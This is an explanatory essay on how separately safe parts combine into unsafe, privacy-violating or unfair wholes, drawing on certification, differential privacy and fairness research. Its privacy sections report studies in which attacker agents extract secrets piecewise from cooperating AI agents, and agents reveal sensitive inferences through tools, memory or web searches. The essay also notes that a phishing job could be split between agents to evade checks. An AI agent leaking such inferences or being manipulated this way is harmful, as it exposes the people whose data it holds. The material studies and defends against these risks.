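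A more serious limit is that nothing in the model can remove a capability once a rule has produced it. Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe, so removing a part can never create a danger. In real systems it can, because some parts exist to restrain others. A caseworker who phoned everyone just below the cut-off would help Irene, but adding the caseworker to {t, n, m} in the model leaves the lost visit in the closure. A modeller could avoid this by adding "nobody phones" as an input to the last rule. The safeguard would then appear only as the absence of that input, and the modeller would have to think of it before writing the rule.

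The model also needs a complete list of rules. If nobody at the county realises that n and m together take visits away from a district, that rule won't be on the list and {t, n, m} will look safe. Methods for finding hazards, such as STPA, are meant to help complete the list.

### Contracts between parts

People nevertheless build safe things from separately tested parts every day. Someone who buys a lamp can plug it in at home without testing it against the power station. The lamp's maker assumes a certain voltage and guarantees that the lamp won't overheat at that voltage. The electricity company guarantees the voltage, and a fuse cuts the current if it rises too high.

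An interface contract puts this kind of arrangement in writing. It states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Computer scientists combine contracts by assume-guarantee reasoning, which in its simplest form uses this rule:

1. Component M guarantees G, whatever its surroundings do.
2. Component N guarantees H, provided that G holds.
3. G and H together imply the safety property P.

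Therefore M and N together have property P.

In the county service, M could be a revised notes assistant that attaches a reason to every missed appointment, or "unknown" if the resident gave none. N could be a revised dashboard that leaves absences caused by transport out of its take-up counts, provided that every missed appointment comes with a reason or "unknown". Together they ensure that an absence never makes a district look less in need of care if the resident has said that a lack of transport caused it. Irene's and her neighbours' missed appointments would not have counted against their district. If managers had then kept the district at 40 visits, Irene would have had one in September, even in 38th place.

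An engineer can establish this property without running the two tools together, and the county can later replace either tool with another that meets the same contract. But the argument proves only P, so Irene could still go without a visit in a month with more applicants. Some privacy guarantees also combine predictably, although many fairness guarantees don't.

The rule is compatible with Spera's proof. Each of Spera's two sets passes a check when examined on its own. A contract for u1 would have to assume that nobody combines it with u2. The union violates that assumption, so the contract gives no guarantee about the union.

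Components often depend on each other in both directions, which makes the reasoning harder. Suppose the triage developer guarantees that a resident in need gets a high score if the office spoke to her in the previous year, and the office guarantees that it speaks every year to each resident with a high score. Together, these guarantees don't ensure that every resident in need gets a high score and hears from the office. A resident in need who starts with a low score and no contact can stay that way without anyone breaking a guarantee, because she never meets the condition for either one.

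The conclusion does follow for a resident whom the office spoke to last year. That contact gives her a high score this year, the high score leads to another contact, and so on. In general, such circular reasoning works if all the guarantees hold at the start and each component keeps its guarantee for one more step as long as the others have kept theirs so far.

### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

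The aviation industry has a strong financial reason to check parts separately. As Rushby explains in *Modular Certification* (2001), certification is a significant part of the cost of aerospace engineering, and if a piece of software could be certified once, its supplier could sell it for many aircraft. Regulators nevertheless certified each aircraft as a whole.

Rushby explains that engineers usually describe how parts connect in normal operation, while certification is largely about what happens when something goes wrong. Concorde's tyres had to bear the aircraft's weight, push water aside on the runway and give off heat safely after the wheels retracted. A supplier could test all of this against a list of requirements. But a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. A description of how a tyre meets a runway would not include this danger, and the same tyre might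 not pose it on a different aircraft.

Three parts can also cause a problem that doesn't appear in any pair of them. In Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior*, engineers verify that A and B together provide one property, and that A and C together provide another. When all three run together, C disturbs the interaction between A and B, so the first property no longer holds even though every part behaves correctly. Rushby gives this as the reason the Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

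*Modular Certification* proposes a narrower kind of separate checking. Engineers would still examine each program as part of a particular aircraft, but they would rely on assumptions about the other programs instead of examining them at the same time. Rushby's example is the software for an engine and for its thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. The method would work only under demanding conditions.

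The shared computer has to keep the programs apart, so that a faulty one can harm the others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly. A faulty program must not be able to overwrite the others' memory or use up their computing time. Rushby calls this partitioning. The computer has to enforce it because a faulty program might not keep to its own memory and time.

Each contract must also cover abnormal conditions. The thrust reverser normally uses data from the engine controller, so its designers must specify what it will do if the data stop or become corrupt, and show that this response is safe. They may still need to assume that the controller never completely loses control of the engine, but the controller's own certification has to establish that anyway.

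Finally, one fault must not set off a series of worse ones. Rushby assigns levels to faults and guarantees, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions. For example, if a component has internal faults at level 2 and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee at level 2 or better, it must do the same.

The county could write contracts like this for its staff as well as its software.

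| | Normal conditions | When information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notes assistant | Attaches a reason to every missed appointment | Marks the reason as unknown |
| Dashboard | Leaves absences caused by transport out of the counts | Shows "not enough data" for a district with many unknown reasons |
| Managers | Move hours towards districts with higher take-up | Leave the hours alone and have someone phone residents |

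If these contracts hold, missing records can't lead to a cut in care. Without them, if the notes assistant stopped working for a week, the dashboard might show the missing records as zero take-up, and managers might move hours as a result. Nobody can prove that managers will keep their part of the contract, but the county can check whether they do.

Partitioning is harder to achieve in an office than inside a computer. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby warns of overlooked connections that run through the equipment the software controls. In the county service, similar connections run through the residents. The recommender sends no data to the notes assistant, but it suggested a class that Irene couldn't get to, which led to a mark on the record the notes assistant keeps.

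When Rushby returned to the subject in slides titled *Compositional Certification*, aviation had taken only small steps towards certifying components separately. It had some arrangements for reusable software and for certifying shared computers in stages, but Rushby knew of no strict certification regime that endorsed building a safety argument from separately assured parts. Certifiers usually examined the whole system and the inside of every component.

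### When an assumption goes unstated

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of a paper by Leveson, attributes the loss to specification and design errors in navigation software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a number format with a fairly low maximum. The value never exceeded that maximum on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and gained horizontal speed faster, so the conversion failed. It also failed in the backup unit, which ran the same software. According to lecture slides by Easterbrook (2005), inspectors missed the error because nobody had documented the assumptions behind the code.

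A contract does not protect against an assumption it leaves out. Engineers could have correctly proved that the software worked at every speed Ariane 4 could reach, but that proof would have been of no use for Ariane 5.

Some assumptions seem too obvious to write down, such as the assumption in airliner certification that nobody will perform aerobatics. But Tex Johnston rolled a 707 twice at an air show in 1955, as Rushby recalls in *Scientific Certification*.

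The developers of the county's triage score made an assumption of this kind when they treated past contacts as a sign of need. Past contacts indicate need only if people who need help can visit or contact the office. That stopped being true in Irene's district when the bus route closed. No contract mentioned the assumption, so nobody knew that the closure was a reason to check the score.

If the developers had written the assumption down, the county could have monitored it. Rushby recommends watching for violated assumptions while a system is running and treating the component responsible as failed. The county might have tracked the share of missed appointments in each district and stopped relying on contact counts wherever that share suddenly doubled. Staff would then have noticed the bus problem in spring, well before the September queue.

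Monitoring doesn't help with a requirement that nobody thought of. Rushby describes systems that fail even though engineers verified every property on their list, because the list lacked a property that people turned out to care about. The county, for example, had probably never written down that losing a bus should not cause a district to lose home care.

### Is safety a property of a model?

Firms build the same large AI models into many different products, so developers would benefit greatly if they could establish a model's safety once, before release. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, developers can't do this, because a safety question makes sense only for a particular use in a particular setting.

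Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open a file, as many genuine emails do. The harm comes from the file, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

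Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children in every setting, because these images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A model can't tell whether the person in an intimate image has consented, but they consider it reasonable for developers to block all such images, because a blanket refusal gives up much less there than it would for email.

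Critics replied that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that intervening in the model is sometimes sensible. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the conditions of use. In the critics' view, choosing among them takes skill, and a general rule for or against work on models doesn't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether tests of a model alone can show that its uses will be safe, while their critics ask whether changes to a model can make its uses safer. One can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Narayanan and Kapoor write that aligning models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave) are not useless. Both sides accept that some safeguards belong in the model and others outside it.

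They still differ over how much to expect from work on the model, and interface contracts help show what this depends on. A model-level safeguard is strongest when its guarantee needs no assumptions about the surroundings, as with refusing to make sexual images of children. It is weak for phishing, because it would rely on an assumption about an attachment, and the model can't check that assumption. The essay doesn't discuss models that cause harm without being asked. A model that tends to deceive its users would be dangerous in almost any product, so developers have good reason to look for that tendency before release.

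The phishing example is also less clear-cut for AI agents than for a model that only writes text. An agent that writes the email and also builds the harmful web page has the context that the text-only model lacks. But a criminal could give the two jobs to separate agents, and neither job would look clearly wrong on its own. This is another case of Spera's unsafe union, and a defence would have to examine both jobs together.

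Regulators choosing whether to regulate the model or the product must also consider how firms respond to one another. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East modelled a developer of general-purpose AI and a second firm that adapts it for a market. They found that a safety requirement for the second firm alone can make the product less safe than no requirement at all, if the requirement is no stricter than what the firms would have done anyway. The result comes from game theory rather than data about any actual law, but it is a reason not to assume that a rule that improves one part will improve the whole.

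*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a way to use evidence about both models and their settings in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case covers the whole system, whether the AI inside it is a narrow tool or one of the most capable general models. For the county's notes assistant, the model's developer could supply evidence about how often the model invents statements by residents, since such errors would do harm in any office. The county would have to supply the evidence about what its managers do when a missed appointment is recorded without a reason.

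## Data collection: how harmless disclosures add up

Suppose the county holds three records about Irene's household. Her application for rent support lists one occupant. Her case note records that she can't leave her brother for long. A delivery record from another benefit shows that his prescriptions go to her address. On its own, that could mean that she collects his medicine. Someone who reads all three records can work out that he probably lives with her, and a rent officer might conclude that she hid a tenant and stop her support.

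Facts that aren't secret can identify a person when they are combined. Postcode, date of birth and gender together are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans, according to earlier database research cited in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

Irene gave the county each of these facts willingly, so the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong better than a view of privacy as secrecy does. In her theory, a flow of information respects people's privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which they shared the information. To judge a flow, one asks who the actors are (the sender, the recipient and the person concerned), what type of information moves, and on what terms, which Nissenbaum calls transmission principles.

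| | Irene to her caseworker | Case note to the rent officer |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Irene tells a caseworker about herself and her brother | Software passes her words to someone she has never met |
| Type of information | Why she missed appointments | Who lives in her home |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get help | Without her knowledge, to check her claim |

The first flow fits the norms of social care and the second probably doesn't. But people can disagree about norms, and the theory doesn't resolve such disagreements. Some residents would want county offices to check claims against each other's files. There is a similar dispute over the use of Medicaid records in American immigration enforcement, since the records contain information that people gave to get health care.

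### When every step looks lawful

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, build on contextual integrity to define a type of harm that reviews of single steps miss. A compositional privacy harm meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. Each step is necessary. If someone removed or changed it, the information would not reach the point where it does harm.
3. The whole chain carries information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting or a law that protects the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

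They contrast compositional harm with cumulative harm, in which every step adds some risk that a reviewer could see. Two systems with weak security are worse than one, but an inspector of either system could notice the weakness and fix it. Inspecting each part more carefully therefore reduces cumulative harm but not compositional harm, where the inspector of each part would be right to find nothing wrong.

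Their main example is X, a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets survivors keep a past diagnosis from insurers. X has switched on a chatbot's memory and talks to the chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits the answers. The insurer's software has no access to the chatbot, but it rates X as a higher risk based on the answers.

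The first condition is the most doubtful. European data protection law allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes and restricts later uses incompatible with those purposes. KC and colleagues reply that the chatbot's declared purpose is "personalised assistance", which covers both conversations. But a purpose broad enough to cover a talk about fear and an insurance form hardly limits anything, and a regulator could reasonably decide that it isn't specific enough. In that case, the chatbot's operator broke a duty at the second step. The insurer may have broken one too, if the law that protects survivors also covers indirect signs of a diagnosis.

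KC and colleagues acknowledge both objections but argue that looking at any single step would still not reveal the problem. This seems right for the insurer, which had no way to know what the follow-ups were for, but wrong for the chatbot. A tester could tell the chatbot about an illness, ask it to fill in an insurance form and read the draft, all without involving an insurer. However, the tester would have to think of insurance, out of everything people might ask a chatbot to write.

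The definition would be more robust if its first condition required only that each step pass the checks people normally apply to it. X's case would then still count if a court later found that one of the companies had broken the law. An appendix to the same work gives a weaker version of the example, in which X has terminal cancer and the insurer's system can use the chatbot's model or memory. Most reviewers would immediately object to that access.

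The second condition holds in the main example. Without the memory, or with a memory that only brought up notes from similar settings, the draft would have contained no hints about X's health. But the condition excludes harms that could have happened by another route. If the insurer could also have bought a list of hospital visitors from a data broker, removing the chatbot would not have protected X. The chatbot's steps would then not be necessary, so the definition would not apply, even though X would still be harmed. Spera's model handles this more easily, because a system can contain several minimal unsafe sets and the designer has to break every one.

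The third condition is easy to apply to X because a law defines what insurers may ask, but it is harder to apply where only custom sets the limits. The condition also requires a real effect, so the three records about Irene's brother are not yet a compositional harm if nobody has acted on them. Safety engineers would call them a hazard, and an assessor would want to find them before anyone acts on them.

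KC and colleagues also set aside cases in which one company pools its own data, because European law already examines those. By that standard, the case of Irene's brother is fairly easy, because one county holds all three records and a regulator could ask it about the combination. Cases are harder when no organisation ever holds all the data.

### Facts divided among agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether AI agents would give away the pieces of a secret one at a time. They gave each agent a table that no other agent had. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match customer numbers to purchases, and the third has insurance claims. An attacker agent questions them in turn and learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test,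 which suggests he is worried about his heart.

The 119 scenarios include sensitive conclusions like this one and harmless conclusions that someone might legitimately need. Reaching either kind requires facts from several agents, so agents that refused every question would protect John but fail at their work.

Patil and colleagues compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out. In the consensus defence, the agents share their records of questions and answers, and any agent can veto a reply. The table shows how often the attacker failed to reach the sensitive conclusion and how often a legitimate request succeeded.

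| Model answering the questions | Method | Attacker failed | Legitimate request succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
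| GPT-5 | Ordinary reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Ordinary reasoning protected people even less than these figures suggest. For Qwen and Gemini, the two percentages add up to 100, so attackers failed exactly as often as legitimate users did. Those models were apparently not distinguishing between the two groups, and about a third of all requests failed regardless of who made them.

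The theory-of-mind defence lowered the success rate on legitimate requests by 12 to 13 percentage points for Qwen and Gemini, but by only two for GPT-5. With the consensus defence, legitimate requests succeeded slightly more often than with ordinary reasoning, though about three in ten still failed.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan describing the steps that would lead to the secret, because they wanted to measure roughly the most that could leak. A real attacker might not have such a plan, and would then have to work out which agents to ask and in what order.

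The defenders also had help, because both defences gave the agents a list of the sensitive combinations. The county would have to write such a list itself and realise that a delivery address matters to a rent claim. The list alone did little for Qwen and Gemini, which stopped the attacker in 35.8 and 33.7 percent of cases. With the list and a record of earlier questions, GPT-5 stopped 92.1 percent of attacks without any loss of success on legitimate tasks, so more capable models may need less elaborate defences.

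### Disclosure without an attacker

Newer experiments involve neither an attacker nor a plan. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, gave a single agent an ordinary task and a choice of six tools. In the paper's opening example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a search for "non-compete validity". It writes in the report that the employee may be looking for another job, and the report goes to the employee's manager.

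Across 1,000 invented cases, six models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7 percent when the conclusion depended on two records to 93.4 percent when it depended on five. Privacy instructions helped only a little. With the models' reasoning modes off, the best instruction left the rate at 86.7 percent. With reasoning on, the best instruction lowered it from 81.4 to 69.8 percent. Retraining one model reduced its disclosure rate from 78.4 to 64.8 percent on a separate set of cases.

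Qiao and colleagues point out that these figures don't estimate how often assistants do this in ordinary use. They built every case around a secret and put a clue to it in each record the task required, so the agent always had a reason to open the records that revealed it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, found much lower rates for assistants that remember earlier conversations. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. With six memory systems, the assistant revealed the full secret in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of 288 invented cases, compared with 22.9 percent when it was given the whole history.

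Part of the gap between the two experiments comes from how the researchers counted cases. Yang and colleagues counted a case only if the assistant named the service, place and date and tied them to the right person in at least two of three attempts. Their tasks also didn't require the assistant to reveal the secret, and the researchers told it not to volunteer private facts. The main results come from a small model that completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, so they may not apply to the assistants most people use.

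Yang and colleagues also tested whether the facts or the links between them matter more. They replaced shared names and reference numbers with labels that differed from one statement to the next, and compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date stayed visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 percent with one memory system and from 15.0 to 1.9 percent with another. This suggests that removing the resident number that links Irene's rent and care files could protect her even if both files kept every fact. But caseworkers use that number to find the right services, and the assistant in the experiment also became less helpful on some tasks and refused more often.

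An agent can also reveal private information through its web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both private company files and the public web. An observer model then tried to guess the private facts from the web searches alone. In one example, an agent searches for a shop's traffic growth in 2020 and then for something else involving the figure 15 percent, and the observer correctly infers that the shop's traffic grew by 15 percent. Training a small model only to answer correctly made such leaks worse. Training it for privacy as well cut them from 34.0 to 6.5 percent of tasks and raised accuracy from 48.7 to 58.1 percent, so protecting privacy doesn't always make an agent less useful.

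Some other high figures measure cumulative harm instead. The CIMemories benchmark tests whether assistants bring up remembered facts that don't belong in the current task, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69 percent for leading models. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model's rate on the same benchmark reached about 26 percent after 48 tasks, but stayed below 5 percent after special training. This second measure counts whether a fact has ever leaked, so it can only rise as tasks accumulate. The violations are serious, but a reviewer could spot each one in a single answer.

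Most leaks may happen early in a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 conversations between agents for up to 20 turns and found that 188 of 311 first disclosures came in the first three turns. A fairly short test would catch most leaks like these, but it would miss a secret whose last clue arrives in another session months later.

Using a second AI model as a reviewer may not solve this. Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked leading models to rate the privacy risk of images. The models rated obvious identifiers well but underestimated the risk from combinations of details, such as a hospital wristband, a room number and a distinctive machine.

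### A privacy loss that can be calculated

For statistics about groups, one can calculate a limit on the damage that combining them can do. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The number seems harmless, but if it rises by one on the day a woman joins the company, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

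Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published number. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that produces the published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Irene's record makes any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. For a simple count, this requires noise that shifts the answer by 10 on average. That hardly matters for a county-wide count of 3,000, but it makes a district count of 13 useless.

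The basic composition rule says that the losses from separate queries add up:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

The ε values add because each query draws its noise independently. The probabilities therefore multiply, and e^ε₁ times e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Steinke shows that no tighter rule exists if the limit must hold for every possible set of answers.

But the worst case requires the noise in every answer to favour the same conclusion, which becomes extremely unlikely over many queries. The advanced rule takes advantage of this by allowing a small probability, δ′, that is roughly the chance of exceeding the limit. For k queries with the same ε,

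ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Suppose the county answers 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each. The basic rule gives a total ε of 100 × 0.1 = 10. For the advanced rule, let δ′ be 0.00001, so ln(1/δ′) is about 11.51. The first term is √(2 × 100 × 11.51) × 0.1, or about 4.80. The second is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 1.05, so the total is about 5.9.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Irene's record is in the data. For these totals, the table shows the most confident the published answers could make this person, leaving aside the small probability δ′.

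| Queries | Total ε | Limit on the outsider's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 100, advanced rule | 5.9 | 99.7% |
| 100, basic rule | 10 | Over 99.99% |

So 100 queries that are each very safe could together come close to exposing Irene. These totals are upper limits, and the real loss may be lower. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) reports a comparison in which the advanced rule gave totals about 30 to 40 percent higher than the best possible calculation. Steinke suggests a δ′ of one in a million or less, and using one in a million would raise the total here from 5.9 to 6.3. The county can use whichever rule gives the lower total, which in this example is the basic rule for fewer than 29 queries.

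The county can also start with a limit on total privacy loss and work backwards. If the limit is 1 over 100 queries, the basic rule allows 0.01 per query. The advanced rule allows about 0.02, so each answer needs about half as much noise. Steinke compares this to dividing up a budget, since a more accurate answer to one query leaves less for the others.

A version of premise 3 is therefore a theorem for this property. If each part meets the guarantee, the whole also meets it, but with a larger ε.

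### Who keeps the budget

Steinke notes that losses add up in this way even if the organisations using data about the same people don't coordinate, but they do have to coordinate to keep the total below a chosen limit. Suppose the dashboard's developer, a university and the state each publish statistics about the county's residents, and each stays within a budget of 1. Each can truthfully report a loss of 1, while by the basic rule Irene's loss could be as high as 3. Only someone who sees every query, or who can impose a share on each organisation in advance, can hold the total at 1. No such person exists for most people's data, and anyone who publishes exact figures is outside the budget.

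Differential privacy also can't protect most of what the county service does. A caseworker needs to know that Irene has a bad hip, and a randomly altered case note would be useless or dangerous. Of the four tools, only the dashboard produces the kind of statistics the method was designed for.

Even there, a small ε doesn't show that a use is proper. If the county added noise to the take-up figures, managers could still see that Irene's district was using fewer hours and move them elsewhere. Her own record would barely affect the figures, so her privacy loss would be tiny, but she would still lose her visit. By contrast, a caseworker who reads Irene's full note learns things about her that no useful privacy budget would allow, which is what Irene wanted when she explained about her brother.

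Information-flow control comes closer to enforcing the norms of a setting. Each piece of data carries a label that stays attached when software combines the data with something else, and a policy limits where data with that label can go. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed ways to protect privacy in AI agents and concluded that only this method addresses both leaks from combining data and inferences across sessions. They found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy.

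The county could label Irene's remark about her brother "for arranging care". Any conclusion that software drew from the remark would carry the same label, and the system would block that conclusion from being sent to the rent office. Someone would still have to write the policy, and a rent officer with both files open could still draw the same conclusion without the software.

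## Allocation: how fair decisions combine into unfair outcomes

Fair decisions can combine into an outcome that is slightly or extremely unfair, and decisions that look unfair can cancel each other out. Fairness has no rule for calculating the combined effect in advance, whereas differential privacy lets an office calculate how the privacy losses from separate releases will add up.

Computer scientists define fairness in two main ways. Individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer someone a service. Let p_u and p_v be the chances that two people, u and v, get a yes, and let D(u, v) be a number from 0 to 1 for how much they differ in ways that matter to the decision. The decision is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

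|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

If two residents need home care equally, D is 0 and their chances must be equal. If D is 0.2, their chances may differ by up to 20 percentage points. This definition is hard to use mainly because somebody has to choose D, and people disagree about who counts as similar.

Group fairness compares averages instead. In a common version, a service must accept equally qualified people from different groups, such as men and women, at the same rate. This is easier to check because it doesn't need a D for every pair. But a service could meet this requirement for women as a whole and still turn away most mothers.

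### Two adverts and one space

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that two individually fair decisions can become unfair when they compete for the same person. Suppose a web page has room for one advert. An employer and a seller of household goods each decide whether to bid for a visitor, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Ana and Ben are equally suited to the job, so the employer bids for each with the same probability, p′. The seller bids for Ana with probability p_A and for Ben with probability p_B, which can fairly differ because Ana is more likely to buy a washing machine.

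The job advert appears only if the seller doesn't bid and the employer does:

- Ana sees it with chance (1 − p_A) × p′.
- Ben sees it with chance (1 − p_B) × p′.

The difference is (p_B − p_A) × p′. If the employer ever bids, this is zero only when the seller bids for Ana and Ben equally often. D is 0 for the job, so any difference is unfair, which completes the proof for this case.

If p′ is 0.8, p_A is 0.5 and p_B is 0.1, the job advert has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 chance of reaching Ana and a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of reaching Ben, even though an inspector who checked either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

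The full theorem covers any rule for settling ties, including choosing at random or letting the visitor choose. It also covers almost any two measures of similarity, as long as each allows for degrees between "the same" and "completely different". Under the theorem, at least one pair of fair decisions will combine unfairly, but not necessarily every pair. Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common in practice, because people differ in how much they are worth to different advertisers.

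They cite two field studies to support this. Lambrecht and Tucker studied science and technology career adverts that were meant to be gender-neutral, and found that delivery could be uneven because other advertisers competed heavily for the attention of certain groups. Datta, Tschantz and Datta also found that adverts differed by gender, but took no position on whether the cause was competition or discrimination by an advertiser or the platform. Therefore, only the first study is evidence for this mechanism.

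The employer might notice the gap and respond in a way that hides it. In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, half of the women are new mothers, and a household advertiser outbids everyone for the mothers. The employer bids for half of each group, so its advert reaches 50 men and 25 women. It then starts bidding for every woman, and the advert reaches 50 men and 50 women. This satisfies group fairness by gender, but the advert still reaches no mothers. The employer may be unable to find this out, because the law may forbid it from collecting data on who has children.

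A dishonest employer could also exploit the competition between adverts. To hire men for a technical job, it could advertise a second job, in team management, to the women who might have applied for the first. The second advert would then take up the space where those women would have seen the advert for the technical job.

### Three ways to repair the result

Dwork and Ilvento's simplest repair is RandomizeThenClassify. The platform picks one advertiser at random, using the same odds for every visitor, and lets only that advertiser bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advert with a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The platform can do this without changing the advertisers' software or asking them to cooperate.

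The drawback is that people see fewer adverts. Ana is no more likely to see the job than before, Ben is much less likely to, and the seller loses half its audience. The space now stays empty 35 percent of the time for Ana and 55 percent for Ben, up from 10 and 18 percent. A platform would have an incentive to offer the empty space to the other advertiser, but the job advert would then have a 0.60 chance of reaching Ana and a 0.76 chance of reaching Ben, which brings back half of the original gap.

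Other odds divide the loss differently. If the platform picks the employer 70 percent of the time, Ana and Ben each have a 0.56 chance of seeing the job advert. That is the average of 0.40 and 0.72, so the employer reaches as many people as before and the seller bears the whole loss.

The employer could also correct the gap itself. The space is free 50 percent of the time for Ana and 90 percent of the time for Ben. If the employer ignores Ben in four out of every nine cases when his space is free, its chance of bidding for him falls from 0.80 to 0.44. The chance that the job advert reaches him is then 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40, the same as for Ana, and the seller's adverts are unaffected.

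| Arrangement | Job advert reaches Ana | Job advert reaches Ben | Household advert reaches Ana | Household advert reaches Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household advert wins ties | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Random choice, equal odds | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Random choice, employer picked 70% of the time | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Employer corrects for the seller | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

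In the last arrangement, a component that looks unfair makes the system fair. An auditor who tested only the employer's software would find that it bids for Ana with probability 0.80 and for Ben, who is equally qualified, with probability 0.44, and would reasonably object. Testing components separately can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

But the repaired software is fair only while the seller keeps bidding in the same way. If the seller's campaign ended, Ana would be almost twice as likely as Ben to see the job. In terms of interface contracts, the employer's guarantee depends on an assumption about another company's behaviour, and that company has no reason to comply. The employer would also need to know how often others bid for each visitor, and collecting that information could invade people's privacy.

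### When one yes is enough, and when every yes is needed

Sometimes the individual decisions matter less than their combined result. A student needs only one college place, and a borrower needs only one loan. If n colleges decide independently and each admits a student with probability p, the student's probability of getting at least one place is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Dwork and Ilvento consider two students, one with a 50 percent chance of admission at each college and the other with a 10 percent chance. Suppose that their difference in ability justifies a gap of at most 40 percentage points.

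| Colleges applied to | Stronger student gets a place | Weaker student gets a place | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 19.0% | 56.0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.1% | 60.4 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 57.0% | 42.7 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 61.3% | 38.5 |

Although each college is fair on its own, together they are unfair to anyone who applies to between two and eight of them. With more applications, the gap eventually closes because both students become almost certain of a place. If the existing colleges are fair together and give everyone at least an even chance of a place, adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the combined system fair.

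Whether the weaker student has grounds for complaint depends on how we measure the gap. With one application each, the stronger student is five times as likely to get a place, but with three each, only about three times as likely. The extra applications therefore count as helpful if we compare ratios, but as harmful under individual fairness, which is based on differences in probability. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that ratios may sometimes be the better measure for comparing groups.

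A simpler unfairness arises when some people apply to more places than others. If two equally able students each have a 30 percent chance at every college, one who can afford two application fees has a 51 percent chance of getting a place, and one who can afford five has an 83 percent chance.

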